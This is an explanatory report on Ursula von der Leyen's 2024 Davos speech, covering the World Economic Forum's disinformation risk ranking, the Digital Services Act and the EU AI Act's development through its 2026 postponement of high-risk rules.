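# Ursula von der Leyen's 2024 Davos speech on AI, disinformation and the EU AI Act

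## What von der Leyen said at Davos, and what led up to it

On 16 January 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, addressed the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. Three of her points bear on artificial intelligence. She named disinformation and misinformation (falsehoods that people spread knowingly and unknowingly) as the top concern for the next two years. She presented the EU's AI Act as a law that builds trust and so lets companies innovate. She also promised European start-ups access to public supercomputers to train large AI models. The Commission published its text of the speech as *Special Address by President von der Leyen at the World Economic Forum* (2024), and the Forum published a transcript of the whole session as *Ursula von der Leyen's speech to Davos in full* (2024). The two versions of the speech differ only in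 minor wording.

The Commission is the EU's executive arm. According to the EU's page on the institution, it alone proposes European laws, which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then adopt or reject. The Forum is a not-for-profit organisation in Geneva that dates from 1971. The World Economic Forum's *Who we are* says it was founded on the idea that business should serve society as well as make money. For the 2024 meeting, the Forum expected more than 2,800 leaders from 120 countries, including about 1,600 from business and more than 60 heads of state or government, according to its *Rebuilding Trust* (2024).

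Von der Leyen relied on two laws that her Commission had proposed. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans a few practices, allows high-risk systems only under conditions such as human oversight, and leaves most other systems alone. It also sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include the models behind chatbots.

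The Digital Services Act covers online platforms. The European Commission says those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must look for the wider risks their services create, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them. Penalties can reach 6% of a company's global turnover, according to the Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2025). When von der Leyen spoke, the law already applied to the largest platforms. Most of the others came under it a month later.

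### The speeches of 2023

Four months before Davos, she had talked about AI in much darker terms. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) quoted a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She said that AI was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, and that the time left to guide it responsibly was shrinking.

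Her answer had three parts, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, which she described as "already a blueprint for the whole world". For governance, she wanted a global panel on the risks and benefits of AI, similar to the IPCC, the body that summarises climate science for governments. The innovation part included the first version of the computing offer, a new initiative to open Europe's high-performance computers to AI start-ups.

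The idea that rules produce trust was also in the September speech, though she had not yet applied it to AI. She told the Parliament that disinformation, harmful content and threats to privacy had led to "a lack of trust" online, and that the EU had responded with its laws on digital services and markets.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, liked most of this speech and praised von der Leyen's plans to cut bureaucracy and to check each new law for its effect on competitiveness. But in *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), the association's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, had one complaint, "the pessimistic portrayal of AI". She wanted to hear about AI as the solution to the climate crisis, as a defence in cyberspace and as a driver of competitiveness. The two differed more over emphasis than content, since von der Leyen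 had said that AI would improve healthcare, boost productivity and address climate change, though only in one short sentence before she moved on to the threats.

On 2 November 2023 she spoke at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. According to the prepared text, von der Leyen (2023), in *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, proposed a framework for the risks of very complex AI systems, with four elements:

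1. an independent scientific community that has the means to evaluate AI systems, including public money and access to the best supercomputers;
2. internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety;
3. a standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident that errors or misuse cause;
4. an international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers".

She took these from older technologies. Nuclear physics had shown why scientists must be free to call out risks, aviation had become safer by reporting mistakes publicly, and in cybersecurity, shared alerts keep the worst attacks from spreading. She added a general principle that companies' responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of their models. A European AI Office, which the AI Act's negotiators were then discussing, could oversee the most advanced models.

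Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on the Act five weeks later. In *Statement by President von der Leyen on the political agreement*, dated 9 December, von der Leyen (2023) made most of the points she would make at Davos. She said that the Act regulates identifiable risks, opens the way for innovation in trustworthy AI, and belongs to the same vision as the opening of the supercomputers. She also said that it would contribute to "global guardrails".

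### The address, part by part

Less of the Davos speech is about AI than the speech's later reputation might suggest. The Commission's text is about 2,100 words long, divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the address, in order | Words (approx.) |
|---|---|
| The risk survey and a call for cooperation | 280 |
| Business and democracy | 220 |
| Ukraine | 330 |
| Energy | 550 |
| Disinformation and the Digital Services Act | 110 |
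| AI as an opportunity, with the supercomputers | 300 |
| The AI Act | 100 |
| Close | 250 |

Von der Leyen began with the Global Risks Report, the World Economic Forum's yearly ranking of risks, based on a survey of people in its networks. She said the top concern for "the global business community" was disinformation and misinformation, rather than conflict or climate, with polarisation close behind. Polarisation came third, according to the Forum's *How can we rebuild trust?* (2024). She said these risks were serious because they limit countries' ability to deal with everything else.

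Her central argument was that governments and businesses have to work on such problems together, and that in Europe they can, because democracies and companies both need stability, investment and freedom. She called 2024 the biggest electoral year in history, with more than 450 million people in the EU among those affected.

She said that nowhere had there been more disinformation than about Ukraine, and offered "some real information": Russia was failing militarily, economically and diplomatically, and Ukraine could prevail if its partners kept supplying money and weapons. In the longest part of the speech, she used energy as proof that cooperation works. Russia had supplied a fifth of the energy the EU consumed in 2021 and a twentieth in 2023. She credited open markets, friendly suppliers and above all investment in clean energy for the drop, and concluded that relying too much on one company,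 country or trade route is risky.

She returned to disinformation only after that. Her remedy was the Digital Services Act, which had defined the responsibilities of large platforms for the content they promote. She said the law mattered even more "in this new era of generative AI". Her response was 110 words long and included no new measures against disinformation, which is rather thin for a problem she had just called the number one concern.

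The Global Risks Report also ranked AI among the top risks for the next decade. Von der Leyen mentioned this, then turned immediately to the opportunity. She called herself a "tech-optimist" and said that, as a doctor by training, she knew AI was already revolutionising healthcare. She argued that first movers would be rewarded and the global race was already on, so Europe "must up its game and show the way to responsible use of AI".

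She said that Europe had nearly 200,000 software engineers with AI experience, a greater concentration than in the United States or China, and that its industrial data was of "unrivalled quality". The supercomputer offer follows from these two strengths. Start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms would get access to develop, train and test large models, much as Microsoft ran ChatGPT on its own machines. They would also get shared European data spaces and large amounts of data in all EU languages.

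Von der Leyen described the offer of computing access for start-ups differently in each speech. In September she presented it as a new initiative. At Bletchley she said the EU "already" gave start-ups access to the supercomputers LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and at Davos she spoke of access that "we will provide".

After discussing the AI Act, von der Leyen closed by saying that the world faced the greatest risk to the global order since the Second World War, but that Europe could meet it with optimism. She also said that freedom in business depends on free political systems. News reports emphasised different parts of the speech. Eunews (2024) covered disinformation, polarisation and Ukraine that day without mentioning AI, while Business Recorder's *‘Europe must up its game’ on AI* (2024) put AI in the headline.

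### From rules to trust to innovation

Von der Leyen spent four sentences on the AI Act itself. In the first two, she recalled that her Commission had felt the need for clear guardrails, and called the Act the first of its kind in the world and an example of how democracies and businesses strengthen each other. In the other two, she argued that the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI create trust, which enables companies to innovate "in all other fields".

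Her one example of a high-risk use was real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. This doesn't quite match what the European Commission had published five weeks earlier. Its *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* put biometric identification in general in the high-risk group, but listed police use of real-time identification in public places among the bans, with narrow exceptions.

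Her argument depends mostly on the middle step, but she did not say whose trust she meant. It could be the trust of citizens who come across AI systems, firms that buy them, or investors. Her conclusion follows only if distrust really holds companies back, and if rules about facial recognition make people readier to accept AI in areas those rules do not cover, such as logistics or accounting. This may well happen, since people who know that somebody checks the dangerous uses may worry less about the rest. But rules also cost money to follow, and she did not weigh that cost against the gain. She also gave no evidence for the link, and for the AI Act there could hardly have been any. She said in the present tense that it "builds trust", but Parliament and Council had not yet formally approved the text, and most of it was to apply only two years after its entry into force.

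In earlier statements she gave other reasons why rules could help innovation. At Bletchley she compared the Act to the guardrails on a motorway, which "are not barriers" and let traffic proceed safely. In December she said that the Act provides legal certainty, which is easier to defend because a company that knows what the law requires can plan around it regardless of how the public feels about AI. At Davos, where the theme of the meeting was "Rebuilding Trust", she used only the argument from trust.

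Von der Leyen also left out several other topics from 2023: extinction, the global panel on AI, and the rules for general-purpose models, although the December agreement contained those rules. She mentioned ChatGPT once, as an example of what supercomputers are for. Darker warnings were still heard at Davos. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke there of an "existential threat" from the runaway development of AI, as Whiting (2024) reports in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*. The text of von der Leyen's address does not show why she dropped these points. An audience of executives may have called for a more optimistic speech, and DIGITALEUROPE had complained about the gloom of her September one, but this explanation is guesswork.

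In September she had called the Act a model for other countries, but she also did not say this explicitly at Davos. "First of its kind" is a claim about timing, and she wanted Europe to show the world the responsible use of AI. Business Recorder wrote that the EU viewed the Act as a possible template for regulation elsewhere. This was a fair account of the EU's position, but it came from the reporter rather than the speech.

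### The press release and the single question

One widely available quotation from the speech is probably not hers. The World Economic Forum's *European Commission President Outlines Vision for Collaboration in Face of Polarization* (2024), a press release issued the same day, quotes her as saying that "Europe is leading the way on responsible AI". Neither transcript contains the sentence. In both, she says Europe "must up its game", which is nearly the opposite, since it implies that Europe is behind where it should be. The press release also includes that phrase, one paragraph before the doubtful quotation. It lists "strengthening" the AI Act among her priorities too, though she did not say this in the speech.

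Careless quotation seems the most likely explanation. In the same release, she wants to "deepen" global collaboration, but both transcripts have "drive", so its writer probably worked from notes or an earlier draft. Businessworld (2024) repeated the line about leading the way as her own words. Whiting, writing for the Forum, quoted the passage as it appears in the transcripts.

The session had time for only one question, and Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder and then its chairman, asked about China rather than AI. He wanted to know what had come of the formula von der Leyen had coined at Davos a year earlier, that Europe should "de-risk" its ties with China without "decoupling" from it. Scalamandrè (2024) had urged her to take up this subject the day before, arguing in *Ursula von der Leyen at Davos* that economic security should be her main focus there. Von der Leyen replied that the G7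 and all 27 member states had taken up the idea, and that China's preparations for export controls on gallium, germanium and graphite had not been "trust-building". She said de-risking meant more suppliers and more trade agreements, and named the recent agreements with Chile, New Zealand and Kenya.

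## Was disinformation the top risk? The survey and the evidence since

Von der Leyen correctly said that misinformation and disinformation ranked as the top risk over two years in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), published six days before her speech. Her attribution of the result to "the global business community" was less well supported. The survey also measures how worried people are, not how much harm false information does. Studies of the 2024 elections found less harm from AI fakes than the ranking might suggest, though researchers still disagree about the harm from misinformation in general.

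### How the survey worked

From 4 September to 9 October 2023, the World Economic Forum surveyed people in its own networks: executives, officials, academics, and staff of international organisations and civil society groups. According to its appendix on method, it received 1,852 responses and kept 1,490 after removing duplicates, empty questionnaires and any that took less than two minutes.

The ranking comes from one part of the questionnaire, which 1,312 people answered. They scored the severity of each of 34 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum then took a simple average of the scores.

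| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 1 | 5 |
| Extreme weather events | 2 | 1 |
| Societal polarisation | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber insecurity | 4 | 8 |
| Interstate armed conflict | 5 | 15 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 29 | 6 |

Misinformation and disinformation ranked first, but its average score of 4.7 out of 7 was only 0.6 of a point higher than that of economic downturn, which ranked ninth. Armed conflict between states, in fifth place, averaged 4.2. About 16% of respondents gave misinformation and disinformation the highest mark, and about a quarter gave it 3 or less.

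Respondents also scored risks lower in general than a year earlier. The top ten averaged 4.3, down from 5.2, according to a World Economic Forum endnote. Disinformation's score of 4.7 was below the previous year's top-ten average, and well below the 5.5 for that year's top risk, the cost-of-living crisis.

Disinformation had still climbed from 16th place to first. Changes to the list may explain part of the rise, but they can hardly explain all fifteen places. The Forum had added seven risks and removed three that described failures of governance, two of them about climate policy, and the 34 risks listed no longer included the cost-of-living crisis under that name. The Forum's explanation was that easy-to-use AI models had already caused an explosion of falsified content just as several large countries were preparing to vote.

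Another question in the survey supports that explanation. Respondents could pick, from a list of 20 risks, up to five that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024. Extreme weather came first, chosen by 66%, and "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" came second, chosen by 53%. Many respondents probably did expect trouble from AI within two years but counted it as disinformation, which would help explain why the adverse outcomes of AI ranked only 29th.

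### Whose top concern?

About 715 of the respondents, or 48%, came from the private sector. Academics made up 19%, government 12%, civil society 10% and international organisations 9%. The headline ranking covered all respondents, but the Forum also broke the results down by group. All five groups ranked disinformation and extreme weather as the top two risks, in one order or the other. Von der Leyen's sentence is therefore close to right for the business people who answered this survey.

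They were a selected group, however. The World Economic Forum's much larger poll, the Executive Opinion Survey, fits the phrase "global business community" far better. Between April and August 2023, the Forum surveyed over 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies and asked which five of 36 listed risks were most likely to pose the biggest threat to their own country in the next two years.

Their answers were quite different. When the Forum averaged the national rankings, disinformation came eighth in the EU (excluding Slovakia). It was first in India and sixth in the United States, but 11th in Britain and Mexico, 18th in Indonesia and 22nd in South Africa. Insurance Journal's *Economic Threats Top List of G20 Business Leaders’ Concerns* (2023) reported that executives in the G20 countries named economic downturn most often, and that it was the top risk in 13 of those countries. The poll did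 not cover China or Russia.

The two results are compatible because the questions differ. A manager in Milan may think that false information is a grave danger to the world but that a recession is a more likely threat to Italy. Still, a listener at Davos would have concluded from the speech that companies around the world worried most about disinformation, which the larger poll doesn't support.

Von der Leyen also told her audience that the top concern was "not conflict or climate". But extreme weather, which she did not mention, ranked second, and environmental risks took the top four places in the ten-year ranking. The survey closed on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack on Israel, so nearly all the answers predate the war in Gaza. The Forum noted this timing problem in its report.

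A survey like this can show what a well-connected group of people fears and how those fears change from year to year, which is useful because these people run companies and ministries and will act on their fears. It cannot show that the fears are justified. All the respondents scored risks as different as disinformation and biodiversity loss, and although they had expertise in many fields, few can have studied both.

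The survey's wording is a further difficulty, because the Forum defined the risk as persistent false information that spreads widely, "shifting public opinion in a significant way towards distrust in facts and authority". Respondents who followed this definition were scoring false information that had already changed what the public believes. Researchers disagree about whether false information usually has that effect.

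### The charge of censorship

Some critics found more to worry about in the speech than its loose reading of a survey. UnHerd (2024) reported the same day that von der Leyen wanted businesses and governments to work together to "quash" disinformation. Valuetainment, an American outlet hostile to her, wrote that she had invited corporate leaders to join a "censorship program". It also reported that Elon Musk, the owner of X, had replied to the speech with one word, "Concerning".

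Von der Leyen did give her critics some material by saying that business had the innovation, technology and talent to fight threats like "industrial-scale disinformation" without explaining what fighting it would involve or who would decide what counted as disinformation. But "quash" was UnHerd's word, and Valuetainment went well beyond the text when it wrote that she objected to disinformation because it made it harder to win consent for climate rules and other policies. She had made only the general point that such risks get in the way of solving other problems.

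The better answer to the charge is in the Digital Services Act, the law she offered as her remedy. It does not make disinformation illegal. National laws and other EU laws determine which content is illegal, and the Act sets out what platforms must do about it. They must let people report such content, deal with the reports, give reasons when they remove a post and allow the author to contest the removal. The Act also rules out any general duty to monitor everything users post.

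Much disinformation is legal, and the Act handles it differently. The largest platforms must assess what the Act calls "systemic" risks at least once a year, including effects on elections and on fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. Their measures against these risks must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. A platform might stop recommending a false story or close the networks of fake accounts that spread it, but the Act does not require it to delete the story. The AI Act separately requires some AI-generated content to be labelled.

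So the Act is not a censorship programme, but part of the objection is still valid. The European Commission decides whether a very large platform has done enough and can fine the company heavily if it thinks not. A cautious company may well remove lawful posts to avoid a fine. "Systemic risk" is also a vague term, and the Commission is a political body with its own opinions on Ukraine, migration and most other subjects that attract disinformation. The duty to protect free expression and the right to appeal to the courts limit this danger but don't remove it.

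The Forum had raised the same worry in the report von der Leyen was quoting. It warned that governments could gain more power to "control information based on what they determine to be 'true'". It listed people imprisoned in Belarus and Nicaragua for what they said online, and others killed for it in Myanmar and Iran. It thought mature democracies could be at risk too. The Forum was not arguing for inaction, since it was equally worried about governments that act too slowly. Von der Leyen cited the report's ranking but not its warning, though a sentence about it would have been a good way to answer her critics in advance.

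### What happened in the elections of 2024

The Forum had predicted that false information could "radically disrupt" elections in several countries over the next two years. Researchers who looked for AI fakes in the many elections that soon followed found fewer than many people had expected.

In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, Stockwell and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no sign that any of these had changed a result, but they found people who were no longer sure whether genuine material was real.

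In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some campaigns, for instance, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. In most of the deceptive cases, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. They concluded that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, so better tools for making it change less than one would think.

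These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, so a good forgery in a private WhatsApp group would not appear in either study. They also don't measure influence, and one well-timed fake could matter more than twenty clumsy ones. Still, people would probably have noticed if AI fakes had thrown the 2024 elections into chaos.

Romania is the most serious counterexample. Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, and in December the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (Hodea, 2026) reports that the Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents alleging massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, amplified in part by networks of bots. TikTok later reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, and more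 than 5,500 items about the election that broke its rules.

An annulled presidential election is an enormous harm, whatever effect the campaign had on the vote. But the annulment doesn't show how many people voted for Georgescu because of TikTok. The central allegation was that fake accounts made him look more popular than he was. This technique is old and doesn't require generative AI, although AI can make the accounts cheaper to run and more convincing.

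### How harmful is misinformation?

Two groups of researchers took up the broader dispute behind the election studies in *Nature* in 2024. Budak, Nyhan, Rothschild and colleagues (2024) argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate exaggerates the problem. They wrote that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who often seek it out because they already hold strong views. They also thought that commentators too readily blame algorithms and social media for wider troubles such as polarisation.

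Ecker, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) countered in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* that false claims have done real damage, and that some of the doubt about this comes from people with a political interest in stopping research on the subject. The false claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen fits their argument. A minority of Americans acted on it, which was enough for it to matter.

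The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Budak and colleagues accept that the fringe can be dangerous, and they want platforms held accountable for what they show it. The groups disagree largely about what to measure. The evidence favours Budak's group on how far misinformation moves the average voter, but a small average effect doesn't rule out serious harm by a few thousand convinced people. Neither group set out to compare disinformation with war or extreme weather, so their findings don't show that it was the graver danger.

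Both papers are mostly about posts and articles. Chatbots can now also argue with each person individually, and two experiments from 2026 suggest how much this might matter. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

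Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by AI in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

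The most likely reason for the gap is that people who discuss a policy with a chatbot for several minutes hear the whole case for it, whereas a stray remark in a conversation about something else is easy to ignore. This is fairly reassuring about secret manipulation, at least of the kind the experiment tried, but more worrying about campaigns that can get voters to talk with a chatbot. Persuasion isn't the same as disinformation, since a chatbot can change minds with true statements. But the worry that AI could shift political opinions is better supported in 2026 than it was when the Forum conducted its survey.

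### Later rankings and the first penalties

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) again ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk over two years, based on a survey in which over 900 experts scored 33 risks between 2 September and 18 October 2024. In the 2026 edition it dropped to second place, behind geoeconomic confrontation, which covers sanctions, tariffs and other economic weapons. The adverse outcomes of AI still ranked 30th over two years but had reached fifth over ten.

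Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has meanwhile focused mostly on issues other than disinformation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, identified three themes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026): the quality of platforms' risk assessments, the safety of children and addictive design.

The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking transparency rules on paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The archive and data access bear on disinformation because outsiders need such data to find organised campaigns. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed fixes, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine is still in dispute, and the US government has said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn it, according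 to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Two larger fines went to online shops. The Commission fined Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce and neglected the risks of its own service. In July 2026, it fined AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). None of the three fines was for failing to limit disinformation.

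The newest cases come a little closer. On 6 November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendation system, but this concerned users' mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. On 3 December it reached another against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for not properly assessing known tactics, such as AI-generated advertisements in which a public figure appears to have made money from an investment. This is AI deception on a large scale, with scam advertisements viewed billions of times in the EU, but its purpose is fraud rather than politics. Meta can still reply before the Commission decides.

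The case about TikTok and the Romanian election matters most for von der Leyen's claim. The Commission opened it in December 2024 and had not decided it by October 2026. That month, DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission was still requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and that other European elections could supply more evidence. He said the aim was to make sure the result reflected only the voters' choice, not to decide who should win. A decision would test the censorship objection better than any of the fines so far, because the Commission would have to say what TikTok should have done about political content during a campaign.

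## The AI Act from the 2023 agreement to the 2026 postponement

When von der Leyen praised the AI Act at Davos, it was still a draft. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023 but settled the technical details only in February 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. Parliament approved the text on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Act appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

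The rules for high-risk systems, the part of the Act she relied on most, still do not apply almost three years after the speech. In July 2026, days before most of them were due to start, the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Her claim that these rules build trust is therefore still untested. The delay is, however, evidence about her other claim, that the rules help companies.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

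The Commission's proposal regulated AI according to its use. Parliament and Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, which became the main obstacle in the last weeks of the negotiations. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Under their plan, developers would publish a "model card" describing what their model can and cannot do, and would face no sanctions at first.

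The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology. Volker Wissing, then Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that if Europe wanted to play in "the top AI league", it had to regulate only the applications of AI. European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha had also pressed for lighter rules.

This argument has some merit, since the same model can write a poem or reject a loan application, and only the second calls for much oversight. But companies that build products on a model usually can't inspect or retrain it, so a law that regulates only uses puts the whole burden on firms that may be unable to fix a fault in the model. A code without sanctions would also have bound mainly the developers who were already careful.

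Parliament mostly won this argument. The negotiators resolved it in their first session, which took 22 of the more than 37 hours of talks, Agence Europe reported. All developers of general-purpose models would have to keep technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The negotiators took training with more than 10^25 computing operations as a sign of "systemic" risk. Developers of models above that threshold would also have to evaluate them, test them by trying to make them misbehave, protect them against attack and report serious incidents. The negotiators kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, as a way to help companies comply.

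The governments got more of what they wanted on policing, the subject of the second session. Parliament had wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but the Council obtained exceptions. The agreement also excluded military uses of AI.

### What the Act regulates

The Act divides AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission shows as a pyramid:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans the practice. One example is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them unfairly because of the score.
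- High risk: the Act allows the system under conditions. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is in this group.
- Limited risk: the Act requires openness. A bank that uses a chatbot must tell its customers so.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no duties. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, are here.

An AI system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when EU product safety law already requires an outside body to check a product before sale, and the AI system is that product or a safety component of it. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second is when the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include exam scoring, credit decisions, asylum applications and help for judges in applying the law.

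According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, a provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people can't be exempted.

Providers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce the risks and test each system before selling it. The training data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers must also write technical documentation and make sure people can oversee the system.

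The chapter on general-purpose models instead bases duties on the model's capabilities, regardless of how anyone uses it. A company that trains a large model and also sells a recruitment tool based on it could therefore have duties under both parts of the law.

### Live facial recognition and the claim to be first

Von der Leyen's example of a high-risk case did not mention the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. The ban has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

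Even then, a court or an independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions, so the rules may vary widely between countries.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. If one of these conditions is missing, the system is generally high-risk instead. A system that a supermarket uses on its own account to scan faces and catch shoplifters would be high-risk, although data protection law might still forbid the practice.

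So her example works for supermarkets but not for police cameras in the street, the use Parliament had cared about most. The example probably weakened her case, because people who fear mass surveillance are likely to find a ban more reassuring than conditions.

Her other description, that the Act was "the first of its kind anywhere in the world", holds only if "kind" means a single law for AI in general. China had already regulated particular types of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) lists China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, 2022 rules on synthetic content and 2023 draft rules on generative AI. Controlling information was a central goal of all three, but they also did other things. For example, the rules on recommendation algorithms forbid excessive price discrimination.

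China issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, half a year before the speech, so it had binding rules for services like ChatGPT while the EU was still arguing about whether to have any. The European Commission now calls the Act the "first-ever comprehensive legal framework on AI". Von der Leyen did not use the word "comprehensive" in the speech.

### How the high-risk rules slipped

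The Act was always meant to take effect in stages. The table shows the timetable as amended in July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and a duty on staff training |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on "nudification" tools |
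| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The delay began with technical standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and a company can hardly know from the text alone how representative "sufficiently representative" data must be. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements an engineer can check. If a company follows them, the authorities must presume that its system complies.

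In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August, but they missed that too, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules.

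Companies thus had a legal duty but no means of showing that they had met it, so the EU changed the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing costs. According to its text in the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council made its decision on 29 June, and the regulation was signed on 8 July. Marcelin's briefing dates the adoption to 29 May, which does not fit this record. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

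The extra time may not be enough to finish the standards. One harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so another delay by the standards bodies would leave the EU with the same choice as in 2026. Marcelin adds that by October the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following harmonised standards would.

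Besides changing the timetable, the amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must now write similar requirements into the separate law on machinery. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Companies must still help their employees learn about AI but no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of knowledge.

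The amendment made the law stricter in one area. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI tools that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps intended for this purpose, and also general image generators if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must correct misuse when they find it or someone reports it, but they do not have to make it impossible.

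### Do the rules build trust, and does trust help companies?

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% thought AI regulation necessary. About four in five said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were assurances such as human oversight and independent checks. This supports the first half of von der Leyen's argument. But people may not act as they say they would, and the survey did not test whether anybody behaves differently once a law exists.

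The evidence for the second half is weaker. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 8% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Use more than doubled while the high-risk rules were not in force, so companies evidently did not need to wait for the trust these rules were supposed to create. Some may have felt safer because they knew the law was coming, but the arrival of much better AI tools is a simpler explanation. The figures don't show that the Act held companies back either, since nobody knows how fast adoption would have grown without it.

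There are few good figures on what the Act costs. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value, excluding any outside checks. According to the amendment, the burden has turned out "heavier than expected" because of missing standards and late authorities rather than the requirements themselves. The amendment contains no new cost estimate.

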